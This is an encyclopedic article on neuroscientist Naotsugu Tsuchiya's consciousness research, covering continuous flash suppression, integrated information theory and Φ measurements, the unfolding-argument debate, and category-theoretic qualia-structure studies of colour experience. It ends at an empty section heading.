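# Naotsugu Tsuchiya on integrated information theory and machine consciousness

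## Tsuchiya's work and the integrated information theory

Naotsugu Tsuchiya is a neuroscientist at Monash University in Melbourne who studies consciousness, or what it is like to have experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. He looks for the brain activity that underlies experience, and much of his work tests or develops the integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. According to IIT, consciousness is the causal power that a system has over itself as a whole and that cannot be reduced to its parts.

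A leading rival to IIT is functionalism, the view that what a system does or computes, rather than its material or wiring, determines whether it is conscious. Functionalism implies that a computer that did everything a conscious brain does would be conscious, whereas under IIT the answer would depend on how the computer's parts physically act on one another. Tsuchiya's profile at Monash University lists among his research questions whether there will be conscious machines or robots, and how anyone could test for this.

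### Career

Tsuchiya graduated from Kyoto University in 2000 with a thesis on how synapses form in cultured rat cerebellum. He then moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). According to Neurotree's *Naotsugu Tsuchiya*, a page in a user-edited academic family tree, the neuroscientist Christof Koch supervised his doctorate there and Ralph Adolphs his postdoctoral research. He completed the doctorate, on attention and awareness, in 2006 and stayed at Caltech until 2010. He then returned to Japan on a grant from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, according to his biography in The Science of Consciousness' *Five Roads to Consciousness 2* (2016), and worked at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Kyoto. He joined Monash University in January 2012 and became a professor there in 2020, according to his profile at The Conversation. In Monash's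 *Getting to know... Nao Tsuchiya*, he said the best part of the job was the discussions in which he and his colleagues try to think up the craziest possible experiments on consciousness.

Tsuchiya has kept a post in Japan as head of the Qualia Structure laboratory at ATR, according to *土谷 尚嗣*, his entry in the Japanese researcher directory researchmap. He also directs Qualia Structure, a project across several Japanese institutions that describes experiences by their relations to one another.

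The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) held its 27th annual meeting at the University of Tokyo in July 2024. The official programme (ASSC, 2024) lists Ryota Kanai, of the company Araya, as chair. It also lists Tsuchiya as a speaker in a symposium on 5 July, "Structural Approaches to Consciousness", and as co-author of talks and posters on subjects including anaesthetised flies and the vividness of colours.

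### Seeing, attending and reporting

To find the brain activity that goes with an experience, experimenters want to change the experience while keeping the stimulus the same. Binocular rivalry does this by showing each eye a different picture, so that people see the two alternately, but the experimenter has little control over the switches. In *Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages* (2005), Tsuchiya and Koch described a more reliable way to hide a picture. One eye receives the picture while the other receives patchworks of coloured rectangles, which vision scientists call Mondrians after the painter. In the usual set-up, which *Moving Stimuli Are Less Effectively Masked Using Traditional Continuous Flash Suppression (CFS)* describes, a new patchwork replaces the old one every tenth of a second. The picture still falls on the retina, but the person does not see it for seconds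 at a time. Fang and He developed a version of the method independently, as *Battle of the Mondrians* recounts.

Tsuchiya and Koch used their method on afterimages, the patches that remain after someone has stared at a coloured shape. Hiding the shape roughly halved the strength of the afterimage, but the shape's visibility did not predict how weak the afterimage would be from one trial to the next. So even an unseen shape left a trace in the visual system. Many laboratories took up the technique. In *On the use of continuous flash suppression*, Yang, Brascamp and colleagues (2014) reported an emerging picture in which the brain processes even the meaning and emotional content of hidden images, though they also found problems with the way many studies used the method. The extent of unseen processing remains arguable, but the fact that some occurs is enough to show that processing a stimulus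 is different from experiencing it.

Attention was the next candidate for a function that might simply be consciousness. In *Attention and consciousness* (2007), Koch and Tsuchiya argued that the two are distinct brain processes and that each can occur without the other. People can direct attention to something they do not see, and the attention changes how their brains process it. People can also make out the gist of a scene at the edge of their gaze while a hard task at the centre takes up their attention. The evidence for consciousness without attention is weaker, since a hard task may leave a little attention to spare. Tsuchiya's group has conceded this in its wording. In a 2018 paper, it refers to conscious access in the "near absence" of attention, and his laboratory's page at Monash University, *Monash Neuroscience of Consciousness*, sums up the result as seeing a lot without attention,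 but not everything.

Matthew Davidson, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2020) later applied the distinction to a tool for measuring consciousness. They made patches flicker on a screen and recorded the brain's rhythmic response to the flicker. Sometimes a patch seems to vanish because the background appears to fill its place. If the response measured experience, it should have dropped when this happened. It rose instead, and the researchers concluded that it followed attention. Earlier studies that treated the same signal as a mark of consciousness may therefore have measured something else.

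Asking people to report what they see raises the same problem, and in a form that is harder to solve. Most experiments on consciousness ask people to press a button when they see something, then compare brain activity on seen and unseen trials. The difference includes activity related to seeing, but also to judging, remembering and preparing to press. In *No-report paradigms* (2015), Tsuchiya, Melanie Wilke, Stefan Frässle and Victor Lamme argued that this had biased the search for the brain basis of experience. They recommended experiments that infer what a person sees from involuntary responses. Frässle and colleagues had already run one, in which they showed the two eyes patterns drifting in opposite directions. The eyes follow whichever pattern the person currently sees, so a camera can track switches in perception without a button press. Much of the activity in the front of the brain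 that accompanied switches when people reported them disappeared when they only looked.

*Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* describes a more recent design, used with patients while individual brain cells were recorded. The researchers showed a face or a place to one eye for a second. They then either flashed a new image to the other eye alone, which hides the first image, showed the new image to both eyes, or changed nothing. The patients did not have to say what they saw, because earlier tests had established that the flash hid the first image.

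These designs still depend partly on report, because researchers must first ask people what they see to establish that the eye movements or the flash go with a change in it. The philosopher Ned Block has also objected that a person who presses no button may still think about the picture, so brain activity that belongs to thinking can still affect the results. Tsuchiya's reason for being wary of equating consciousness with report holds despite these objections. A report is evidence of experience, often the best there is, but the brain can do part of the work of reporting separately from seeing, and people may see more than a button press conveys. His laboratory's research plan separates work on consciousness itself from work on its relationship to functions such as attention, working memory and metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking).

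### From experience to physical causes

Tononi starts from experience itself instead of defining consciousness by what it lets a person do. He takes five properties, which he calls axioms, to be true of every possible experience, and matches each with a postulate, a requirement on physical systems. The table follows the 2015 version of the theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains it.

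| Property | In experience | In the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An experience is real, and exists for the one who has it | The system has causal power over itself |
| Composition | It has structure, such as a colour and a shape | Elements combine, and the combinations have causal power too |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The system's causal powers specify one particular state |
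| Integration | It is a single whole | No cut into separate parts leaves the causal powers as they were |
| Exclusion | It has definite borders | Of all overlapping groups of elements, only the one with the most irreducible causal structure counts |

Causal structure here means the pattern of what affects what inside a system, as opposed to its inputs and outputs. Someone who sees a white billiard ball experiences its whiteness and roundness together, rather than first seeing a colourless ball and a shapeless white and then combining them. Tononi infers that whatever in the brain corresponds to the experience must be equally indivisible, with the neurons involved acting on one another so that no group of them could act independently without changing the whole.

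Tononi holds that an experience is identical to such a causal structure, not merely produced by it or reliably indicated by it. The amount of consciousness corresponds to how irreducible the structure is. The quality of the experience, such as what makes seeing red different from hearing a trumpet note, corresponds to the structure's form.

One can accept all five axioms and still reject a later step in the argument. "Consciousness has causal power" does not follow deductively from "consciousness exists". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, epiphenomenalists, who think that experiences have causes but no effects, accept the premise and deny the conclusion. Tononi replies that the postulates are the best explanation of the axioms rather than a consequence of them. Even so, a cautious theorist could treat the causal structure as a requirement for consciousness without accepting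 that the two are identical. The case for IIT therefore depends on the theory being right about brains as well as on the axioms.

The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has more neurons than the cortex, yet surgeons can remove it with hardly any effect on consciousness. The number of neurons therefore cannot be what matters, and Tononi attributes the difference to how they connect. This fact about the cerebellum helped to motivate integrated information theory. Tsuchiya's Monash profile lists the same contrast between cortex and cerebellum among the questions he wants to answer.

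### What Φ measures

Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of how far a system's causal power exceeds that of its parts taken separately. The formula has changed several times. An early version, in Balduzzi and Tononi's *Qualia* (2009), is the easiest to follow.

They begin with a light detector made of two elements, a sensor and a detector that switches on if the sensor was on a moment before. Each element is either on or off, so four past states are equally likely before the present state is known. If the detector is now on, the sensor must have been on, which leaves two of the four past states. Halving the possibilities gives one bit of information. A camera chip with a million such detectors generates a million bits. Cutting the chip into a million separate pieces would change nothing, because no detector affects any other. The separate pieces generate all the information, so Φ for the chip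 as a whole is zero.

To capture this, Balduzzi and Tononi compare two probability distributions over past states. Call *p* the distribution that the present state of the whole system implies, and *q* the one that results from treating each part as a system on its own, with everything that reaches it from outside counted as noise. Then

Φ = Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all past states, and the parts are those of the cut that leaves the least information unaccounted for. Choosing that cut matters, because a system is only as integrated as its weakest seam. In one of their examples, four elements each switch on when they receive two or more signals. The whole generates 4 bits, and 2 of them remain after the parts have had their share.

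Two units are enough to show the idea. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with all four starting states equally likely.

Suppose first that at each tick A takes B's old value and B takes A's. The pair's present state then determines its previous state exactly (if it is now 10, it was 01), so the pair carries 2 bits about its own past. But A's present value reveals only B's previous value, so A alone carries 0 bits about its own past. The same is true of B.

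If each unit instead copies itself, the pair again carries 2 bits about its past. But A and B each carry 1 bit about their own past, so the whole carries no information beyond what the parts carry separately.

This example illustrates integration but does not use the current formula for Φ. The latest version of the theory, IIT 4.0, from 2023, considers effects as well as causes and replaces the distance between distributions with a different measure. In every version, Φ depends on what a system would do in states it may never enter, which its activity alone does not reveal. In the example, either pair stays at 00 or 11 if it starts there, so a recording of the two pairs would show the same unchanging activity. An experimenter would have to flip a unit to discover that in one pair the change passes to the other unit.

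Swapping values and holding them are different computations, so a functionalist need not be troubled yet. Functionalism and IIT conflict over systems that do the same job with different wiring. For any fixed stretch of time, an engineer can replace a network that has feedback loops with a longer chain that has none and gives the same output for every input. A functionalist who goes by inputs and outputs must treat the two alike. Under IIT, the chain has no consciousness because its later elements never act back on earlier ones.

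Because Φ depends on unvisited states, it is also infeasible to compute exactly for large systems. The calculation requires the system's response to every possible state, and *n* on-off units have 2ⁿ states. It also requires comparing every group of units within the system and every way of cutting each group. Even with cuts limited to two parts, 10 units have 1,024 states and 28,501 combinations of group and cut, and 20 units have about a million states and 1.7 billion combinations. The states of 300 units outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers who measure integrated information in real brains, including Tsuchiya, therefore analyze a few recording channels at a time or use approximations.

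## Can the theory be tested?

Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain, so Tsuchiya's group tests IIT with quantities that it can calculate from real recordings and that stay close to what the theory describes.

### Seen and unseen faces

One of these quantities is Φ* (phi-star), which *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* defined. It replaces causal power with prediction. Suppose that electrodes record the voltage at several places on the brain. Knowing the voltages a few milliseconds ago reduces the uncertainty about the voltages now, and the size of that reduction is the mutual information, *I*, between past and present. Now pretend that the electrodes fall into separate groups that do not interact, and work out how much the past reveals under this false assumption. Call the result *I**. Then

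Φ* = *I* − *I**,

where the grouping is the one that loses the least information, after a correction for the number and size of the groups. Φ* always lies between zero and *I*, as a share of the total information should. At least one rival measure can fall below zero.

In *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography* (2017), Haun, Oizumi and colleagues used Φ* to study what people see. Tsuchiya was the senior author. The participants were six neurosurgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe. In the main task, the researchers showed a face for a fifth of a second under continuous flash suppression. The patients said which of two intervals had contained the face and rated its visibility from one to four. The same face at the same contrast was sometimes visible and sometimes not. In a second task, a face appeared for 13 milliseconds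 before a patch of visual noise replaced it. In a third, the patients looked at unhidden faces, houses, tools and patterns for half a second each.

IIT identifies an experience with a whole structure, so the researchers needed more than a single value of Φ*. They calculated Φ* for each of the 11 possible subsets of two or more channels from a set of four recording channels. If IIT is right, similar experiences should go with similar patterns of these 11 numbers. For comparison, they also built patterns from mutual information and from entropy, which here measures how widely the voltages vary. They then grouped small batches of trials by the similarity of their patterns, without tuning any weights to improve the match.

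Across 22 combinations of patient, task and electrode site, the Φ* patterns matched what patients saw more closely than either alternative did (*p* < 0.001 for both comparisons). They also matched more closely in all three patients for whom the researchers could restrict the comparison to faces of identical contrast. In one patient, a site on the right fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces, produced similar patterns in all three tasks whenever the patient saw a face.

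Most of the sites the researchers searched did no better than chance. For the main comparison they picked the sites where Φ* rose most after a picture appeared, which might have favoured Φ*. Φ* still did better than the other measures when they picked sites by those measures instead, though overall accuracy tended to be lower. The problem of report also applies here, since the patients' ratings and answers decided which hidden faces counted as seen. The third task partly addresses this, because most of its trials required no response.

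A theorist who rejects IIT can accept all of these results. Haun and colleagues point out that calculating Φ* removes first the activity that does not carry over from one moment to the next, then the activity that stays within one part, leaving only the interaction between parts. Anyone who thinks that recognising a face requires groups of neurons to exchange information would expect this interaction to correlate with seeing the face, even if they did not think the interaction was the experience itself. The researchers did not present the study as a direct test of IIT. Each electrode sums the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, and four channels cannot show where the borders of the larger conscious system lie.

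### Flies under anaesthesia

Leung, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated information structure collapses with anesthetic loss of conscious arousal in Drosophila*, came closer to the theory's own mathematics. A probe inserted through the eye of each of 13 fruit flies gave 15 channels of recordings, from the outer visual areas to the centre of the brain. The flies first breathed air and then 0.6 per cent isoflurane, an anaesthetic that stopped them from reacting to puffs of air. They responded again once the gas was turned off.

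The researchers took 18 seconds of recording from each condition and treated a channel as "on" whenever its voltage was above its median. Four such channels have 16 possible states. For each state, they counted how often each channel was on four milliseconds later, and fed the resulting table of probabilities into software that computes Φ according to the theory's third version. The software also gave 15 smaller values, one for each subset of the four channels, which they collectively called the integrated information structure. They repeated the calculation for all 1,365 ways of choosing four channels out of 15.

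Φ was lower under anaesthesia in 12 of the 13 flies, and the values in the structure fell too. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell waking from anaesthesia. Within a single fly, it was about nine percentage points more accurate with the whole structure than with Φ alone. For flies left out of its training, the structure had no reliable advantage.

Other results did not fit the researchers' expectations. Anaesthesia affected smaller groups of channels proportionally more than larger ones, although it disrupts long-distance communication in the brain and so should have affected the larger groups most. Single channels, which have no parts to separate, distinguished waking from anaesthesia about as well as Φ did. The formula may therefore partly measure a channel's influence on its own next state rather than integration between channels, although the researchers checked that single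 channels did not account for the structure's better performance.

The table of probabilities also falls short of what the theory requires, because it comes from observing the brain, and nobody can set an intact brain into each of its possible states. Leung and colleagues give the example of two flies that receive identical stimulation. Activity in one fly's brain would predict activity in the other's, so someone calculating from observation alone could mistake the pair for one integrated system. This problem weakens the study's most interesting biological suggestion, that feedback runs throughout the fly brain, including outer visual areas that many biologists regard as largely one-way. The researchers said their results could neither confirm nor refute IIT, because nobody knows whether flies are conscious and the study applied only part of the theory.

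### Inspired by the theory, or testing it

The choice of approximation can decide the result. In *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, an early measure that subtracts the information in the parts from the information in the whole did not fall consistently when people lost consciousness, but a revised measure did. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* applied the revised measure to brain scans of humans, macaques, marmosets and mice, and found that it fell under every anaesthetic except one drug combination in mice. This is good evidence that anaesthesia disrupts some kind of integration, but weaker evidence for IIT, because researchers can attribute a failed result to the measure rather than the theory.

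Tsuchiya has acknowledged part of this problem. Mediano and colleagues had proposed dividing IIT into a strong form, the search for a universal formula for consciousness, and a weak form, the search for practical measures that correlate with it. In *Separating weak integrated information theory into inspired and aspirational approaches* (2023), Leung and Tsuchiya replied that the weak form mixed two kinds of research. In "IIT-inspired" work, researchers borrow the ideas of information and integration but drop the reasoning from experience to physical causes. In "aspirational-IIT" work, they keep as much of the theory's framework as they can and state what they have given up to make the calculation possible. Leung and Tsuchiya put the human and fly studies in the aspirational group.

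They also admitted that IIT's central claim is difficult to test in practice, and that most research had evaluated measures inspired by the theory instead of testing the theory itself. This distinction weakens some of IIT's best-known support. Advocates have often cited the perturbational complexity index, which measures the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse and is low in coma and high in wakefulness. Leung and Tsuchiya classify it as merely inspired by IIT, because one coarse pulse cannot reveal a causal structure. They suggest that researchers may need finer tools to do this, such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

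Better tools would shrink the gap between the approximations and Φ. They would not help with an objection that concerns even a perfect measurement.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, aimed this objection at every theory that ties consciousness to causal structure. It has four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these rest on people's reports.
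2. For any network with feedback loops there is a feedforward network, one without loops, that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The reverse also holds.
3. If two systems have the same inputs and outputs, no experiment can tell them apart except by measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that particular internal workings indicate consciousness, because how the two are connected is what they are trying to find out.

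IIT rules out consciousness in the feedforward copy. Its defenders have no evidence for this claim, since the copy passes every test that the original passes, but if they give it up, the theory is false. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is either false or outside science.

The second premise rests on theorems showing that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function to any desired accuracy, though the feedforward version often needs many more neurons. Engineers have built both kinds to play Atari video games better than people do. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the part of a patient's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the old tissue would have sent. The patient still says that the rain sounds like music, and would give the same answers as before in every hearing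 experiment. Yet if the theory ties hearing to the loops the surgeon removed, the patient no longer hears. They also describe a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

They can explain results like those from the flies. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and loops let it do more with fewer neurons. Integration may therefore rise and fall with consciousness in real animals only because both go with an efficiently working brain. Φ could then be a useful indicator of consciousness in people even if IIT is wrong about what consciousness is.

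Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to the unfolding argument*, rejected the third premise. A draft of their paper, quoted in the SelfAwarePatterns blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), rewords the premise to say that experiments relying purely on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two systems. Researchers can still distinguish them by studying their internal mechanisms and how these relate to reports of experience. Tsuchiya and his colleagues accused their opponents of behaviourism, the doctrine that psychology should study only outward behaviour. They added that many scientific theories make some untestable predictions, and that people should judge a theory by the predictions they can test.

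The second point answers the charge that IIT lies outside science. Physicists accept what general relativity implies about the interior of black holes, from which no signal returns, because the theory has succeeded in the cases they can check. The blog's author, a functionalist with little sympathy for IIT, thought this was the strongest part of the reply and agreed that the original argument went too far.

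The change to the third premise achieves less. The original wording already made an exception for measurements of internal workings, and the fourth premise was there to rule that exception out. To restore it, the reply needs a way to learn from internal workings without assuming IIT, and it has one for ordinary human brains. Researchers could disrupt feedback in a small region and ask people whether their experience changed, to find out whether human experience depends on feedback there. But the disruption would also change what the region does, so a functionalist would predict the same result. To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to remove the loops and keep the function, as the imaginary surgeon does, and then the patient's reports would stay the same by design. The comparison with general relativity is weaker here too, because functionalism can explain the same human data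 and differs from IIT mainly on cases nobody can check.

The argument also poses a problem for functionalists. Many different procedures can sort a list of names into the same order, and a vast table of stored answers could in principle imitate a person in a conversation of any length. Most functionalist theories say that the procedure matters, but researchers cannot tell which procedure a system follows if inputs and outputs are their only evidence. Doerig and colleagues reply that functionalist theories survive because the same function can be built with or without loops. Ganesh (2020), in *C-Wars*, likewise holds that a broad class of these theories escapes the argument. But they escape completely only if "function" means the outputs a system produces in response to its inputs. If a theory also requires a certain inner procedure, researchers have to look inside the system to test it, just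 as they do for IIT.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, also argued that if a system could say all the same things with a different experience or none, then in IIT experience makes no difference to what anyone says. People's reports about their experience would then be untrustworthy, and accepting IIT would undermine its own axioms, which rest on such reports. This goes too far, since the fact that a loudspeaker can play the word "ouch" without pain is no reason to doubt a person who says it after touching a stove. In a human brain, the causes of the report may include the structure that IIT identifies with the experience. The objection does show how much IIT depends on that connection holding in people, since no experiment on reports could reveal its absence.

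### The contest with global workspace theory

A large experiment tested IIT's predictions about ordinary human brains against those of a rival, the global neuronal workspace theory. Under that theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a leading part. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of 12 laboratories, ran the study as an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories commit to predictions before anyone collects the data. According to Scientific American, the consortium posted preliminary findings in 2023 and published the full results in *Nature* in April 2025, and the outcome was effectively a draw.

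Both theories made predictions that failed. IIT's supporters had expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised during an experience, but the researchers did not find this. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* also reports that the researchers could not read every content of consciousness from activity in the prefrontal cortex, although the workspace theory suggests this should be possible. They also failed to find a burst of activity, known as ignition, where that theory predicted one.

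The missing synchronisation counts against IIT as its supporters apply it to the brain, and it shows that the theory can lead to wrong predictions. But the experiment did not measure Φ. The prediction came from combining IIT with assumptions about which parts of the cortex have the right wiring and how their activity should look from outside. A defender can give up one of those assumptions and still keep the axioms and the claim that experience is identical to causal structure.

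In September 2023, a few months after the preliminary results appeared, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They complained that experiments had tested only side claims and not the theory as a whole. Other researchers immediately criticised the letter as poorly reasoned and disproportionate, according to The Conversation's *Consciousness: why a leading theory has been branded pseudoscience*. Both camps said they were protecting the field's reputation, the signatories from IIT and their critics from careless accusations.

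Four months before the letter, Tsuchiya and Leung wrote that IIT's central claim was hard to test in practice, and they proposed a research programme to make it easier. In 2025, critics of IIT made the stronger charge in *Nature Neuroscience* that its core claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi and a large group of colleagues replied in the same journal, under a title that described the dispute as a clash of two paradigms. Tsuchiya signed the reply, so he supported its defence of the theory, though he may not have chosen its wording.

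Finer recordings and the ability to set neurons directly would answer the practical charge, and studies like those on the patients and the flies are early steps towards that. The other charge would remain, because no recording would settle whether a feedforward copy of a brain has experiences. Tsuchiya's 2020 answer was to judge a theory by the predictions that people can check, which is a fair way to assess IIT as an account of human brains. Under this approach, whether to accept what IIT implies about the copy depends on how well it explains human experience compared with rival theories, and experiments so far have not shown that it does better.

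## Describing experiences by their relations

To judge how well a theory explains human experience, researchers need a description of experience precise enough to compare with a brain recording. A phrase like "the redness of red" is too vague for this, and people who try to define it soon resort to comparisons, such as saying that it is like this wine, or closer to orange than to blue. Tsuchiya proposes using these comparisons as the description. He calls the network of relations among a person's experiences a qualia structure. A quale is what an experience is like for whoever has it.

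In *A relational approach to consciousness*, Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021) point out that other fields manage without direct definitions. Some linguists hold that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and astronomers study black holes through their effects on nearby matter. The mathematical support for treating experience the same way comes from the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory.

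### The Yoneda lemma

A category is a collection of objects with arrows between them. An arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C must combine into an arrow from A to C, and in a longer chain the result must not depend on which arrows are combined first. Every object has an identity arrow to itself, which changes nothing when combined with another arrow. In one of Tsuchiya and Saigo's examples, the objects are the experiences of a red sunset, a red crayon and red wine, and an arrow between two experiences means that they are nearly indistinguishable in colour.

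Write hom(A, X) for the set of all arrows from A to X. Let *h*ᴬ stand for all these sets together, one for each object X, along with the way that arrows between the objects carry one set into another. *h*ᴬ is then a complete list of A's relations. Let F be any other rule that assigns a set to each object and a function to each arrow while respecting combination. The Yoneda lemma states that

Nat(*h*ᴬ, F) ≅ F(A),

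where Nat(*h*ᴬ, F) is the collection of all consistent ways to translate *h*ᴬ into F. The consequence that matters for experience is simpler:

*h*ᴬ ≅ *h*ᴮ if and only if A ≅ B.

Two objects A and B in a category are isomorphic, written A ≅ B, if there are arrows from A to B and from B to A that compose to the identity in either order. If A and B have matching relations to every object in the category, they are isomorphic, so they count as the same object within it.

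A's list includes A's identity arrow, whose partner in B's list is an arrow from B to A, and B's identity arrow likewise has a partner from A to B. Because the match respects combination, each of these two partner arrows undoes the other, which makes A and B isomorphic. The proof doesn't require looking inside A or B, but it uses arrows between them, so both must belong to the same category. One person's experiences of red at the centre of gaze and at the edge can meet this condition because that person can compare them, but two people's experiences of red cannot, at least not directly, because nobody has both.

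To apply the lemma, one must also choose suitable arrows. "Nearly indistinguishable" works for the sunset, the crayon and the wine, but not for a long row of paint samples that runs from red to orange in tiny steps. Each sample is nearly indistinguishable from the next, so the rule of combination implies that the first is nearly indistinguishable from the last, even though one is red and the other is orange.

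Tsuchiya and Saigo tried the idea on the checker-shadow illusion, in which two squares of a checkerboard look very different although they are physically the same shade. The squares relate differently to their neighbours, so the lemma implies that they should look alike without those differences. When the neighbouring squares were white, Saigo saw the two as the same, while Tsuchiya found them much more similar but could still tell them apart. Both suggested that all-or-nothing arrows might be too coarse, and conceded that the lemma never gives surprising results when there is at most one arrow between any two objects.

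### From arrows to distances

Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo (2022), in *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure*, therefore replaced bare arrows with degrees of similarity. In the version that suits colour, every ordered pair of experiences has a number, *d*(*a*, *b*), for how dissimilar they are. The rules for identity and combination become

*d*(*a*, *a*) = 0 and *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*).

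The row of paint samples is no longer a problem, since many small differences can add up to a large one. The Yoneda lemma has a counterpart here too. Suppose *a* and *b* are equally dissimilar to every experience *x*, so that *d*(*a*, *x*) = *d*(*b*, *x*). Setting *x* = *a* gives *d*(*b*, *a*) = 0, and setting *x* = *b* gives *d*(*a*, *b*) = 0, so the dissimilarity between the two is zero in both directions.

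Neither rule requires *d*(*a*, *b*) to equal *d*(*b*, *a*). This is an advantage because people may judge red followed by pink differently from pink followed by red, according to Closer To Truth's *Tsuchiya's Relational Approach to Qualia*, a summary that Tsuchiya checked in 2025. People's ratings are more likely to break the second rule. For example, someone might rate *a* and *b* one step apart, *b* and *c* one step apart, and *a* and *c* four steps apart. The project's first task is therefore to test whether experiences meet the conditions for an enriched category, according to a grant summary from FQxI, a foundation that funds research on fundamental questions.

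Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025) use mathematics from quantum theory to model cases in which the order of judgements matters, without assuming that quantum physics plays any special part in the brain. Judging an experience may change it, and if it does, a fixed table of distances can only approximate the qualia structure.

### Theories as maps

Comparing different people, or a mind with a brain, means comparing whole categories. A functor is a map from one category to another that keeps the structure: it sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, so that

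F(1ᴬ) = 1 at F(A), and F(*f* ; *g*) = F(*f*) ; F(*g*).

Here 1ᴬ is A's identity arrow, and *f* ; *g* means "*f*, then *g*". A device that measured levels of consciousness would be a simple functor if it gave each level a number and never gave a higher level a smaller number than a lower one.

Tsuchiya and Saigo want to recast theories of consciousness in this form. IIT identifies an experience with a causal structure in a single step. Tsuchiya and Saigo would first describe experiences as one category, then the physical side as another, and then measure how well the two match. They propose to use the structure of experience as a "gold standard" for testing theories. Every theory, including IIT and the global workspace theory, would have to predict from neural data which experiences a person will find alike, and how alike. The experiment on seen and unseen faces, which compared patterns of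 integrated information with what patients saw, was an early attempt at this kind of matching.

Finding a functor is a weak test, because functors can exist even between experiences that differ. In another of Tsuchiya and Saigo's examples, Ms X finds three reds nearly indistinguishable, while Mr Y can tell them all apart. There are 27 functors from his category to hers and three from hers to his. Each functor from hers to his maps all her reds to a single one of his. A theory that assigned the same brain state to every experience would pass the test in the same way. They therefore look for a stricter match, called categorical equivalence, in which mapping any object to the other category and back gives an object isomorphic to the original.

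### Matching without labels

Researchers who compare two people's judgements of colour usually match red with red and green with green. This assumes that colours with the same name look the same to both people. John Locke's inverted spectrum raises the possibility that tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, though both call tomatoes red. Unsupervised alignment ignores the labels and matches colours only by how each relates to the others in the same person's judgements.

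Suppose one person judges colours *a* and *b* to be 1 apart, *b* and *c* to be 4 apart, and *a* and *c* to be 5 apart. A second person's colours, *x*, *y* and *z*, have no labels, but *y* and *z* are 1 apart, *x* and *z* are 4 apart, and *x* and *y* are 5 apart. In the first set, *b* is the only colour that is 1 from one colour and 4 from the other. In the second set, only *z* is, so *b* must match *z*. It follows that *a* matches *y* and *c* matches *x*, and no other one-to-one match preserves all three distances. If the three colours were all equally far apart, any of the six possible matches would preserve the distances, and we could not tell from the relations which colour was which.

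Real judgements never agree exactly, so the researchers look for the match that distorts the distances least. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, finds the table Γ that minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in the first set, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between *k* and *l* in the second, and Γᵢₖ is how much of colour *i* goes to colour *k*. With *n* colours, every row and column of Γ adds up to 1/*n*. In the example, the correct match costs nothing. Swapping the partners of *a* and *b* leaves one distance right and makes two wrong by 1. Each error counts twice, once in each order, with a weight of 1/9, so the cost is 4/9.

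Checking every one-to-one match soon becomes impossible as the number of colours grows, since 93 colours allow about 10¹⁴⁴ of them. The researchers instead start from many random tables, improve each step by step and keep the best result, which may not be the best possible.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, applied the method to judgements collected online. Tsuchiya was one of the two senior authors. After exclusions, the sample contained 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind and whose screening test answers fitted that description. Most of the second group probably had some red-green deficiency. On each trial, participants saw two coloured discs for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale.

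Nobody judged all 4,371 pairs of colours, so the researchers pooled ratings from random groups of 128 people. For each group, they placed the 93 colours as points in a space so that the distances between points fitted the ratings. They then aligned the spaces of two groups and matched the colours between them. The table gives the percentage of colours whose best match was the same colour, or whose best three or five matches included it, averaged over 20 random pairs of groups.

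| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51 | 83 | 94 |
| Atypical with atypical | 57 | 87 | 95 |
| Typical with atypical | 3.8 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Chance | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.4 |

The method matched most colours to themselves or to one of a few alternatives when both groups had the same kind of colour vision, but it mostly failed when one group was colour-blind and the other was not. A comparison that used the colour labels would have suggested that the groups were similar, since the tables of distances for one such pair had a correlation of 0.66. The failure probably came from reddish and greenish colours, which lay close together for the colour-blind participants and far apart for the others. The two samples also did slightly different tasks, with discs in different positions and differently numbered scales, but these differences are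 unlikely to have produced exactly the confusion expected from red-green colour blindness.

The study did not test whether the raw judgements meet the conditions for an enriched category. Distances between points in ordinary space are always symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, even if the raw judgements do not.

### Children, words and colour

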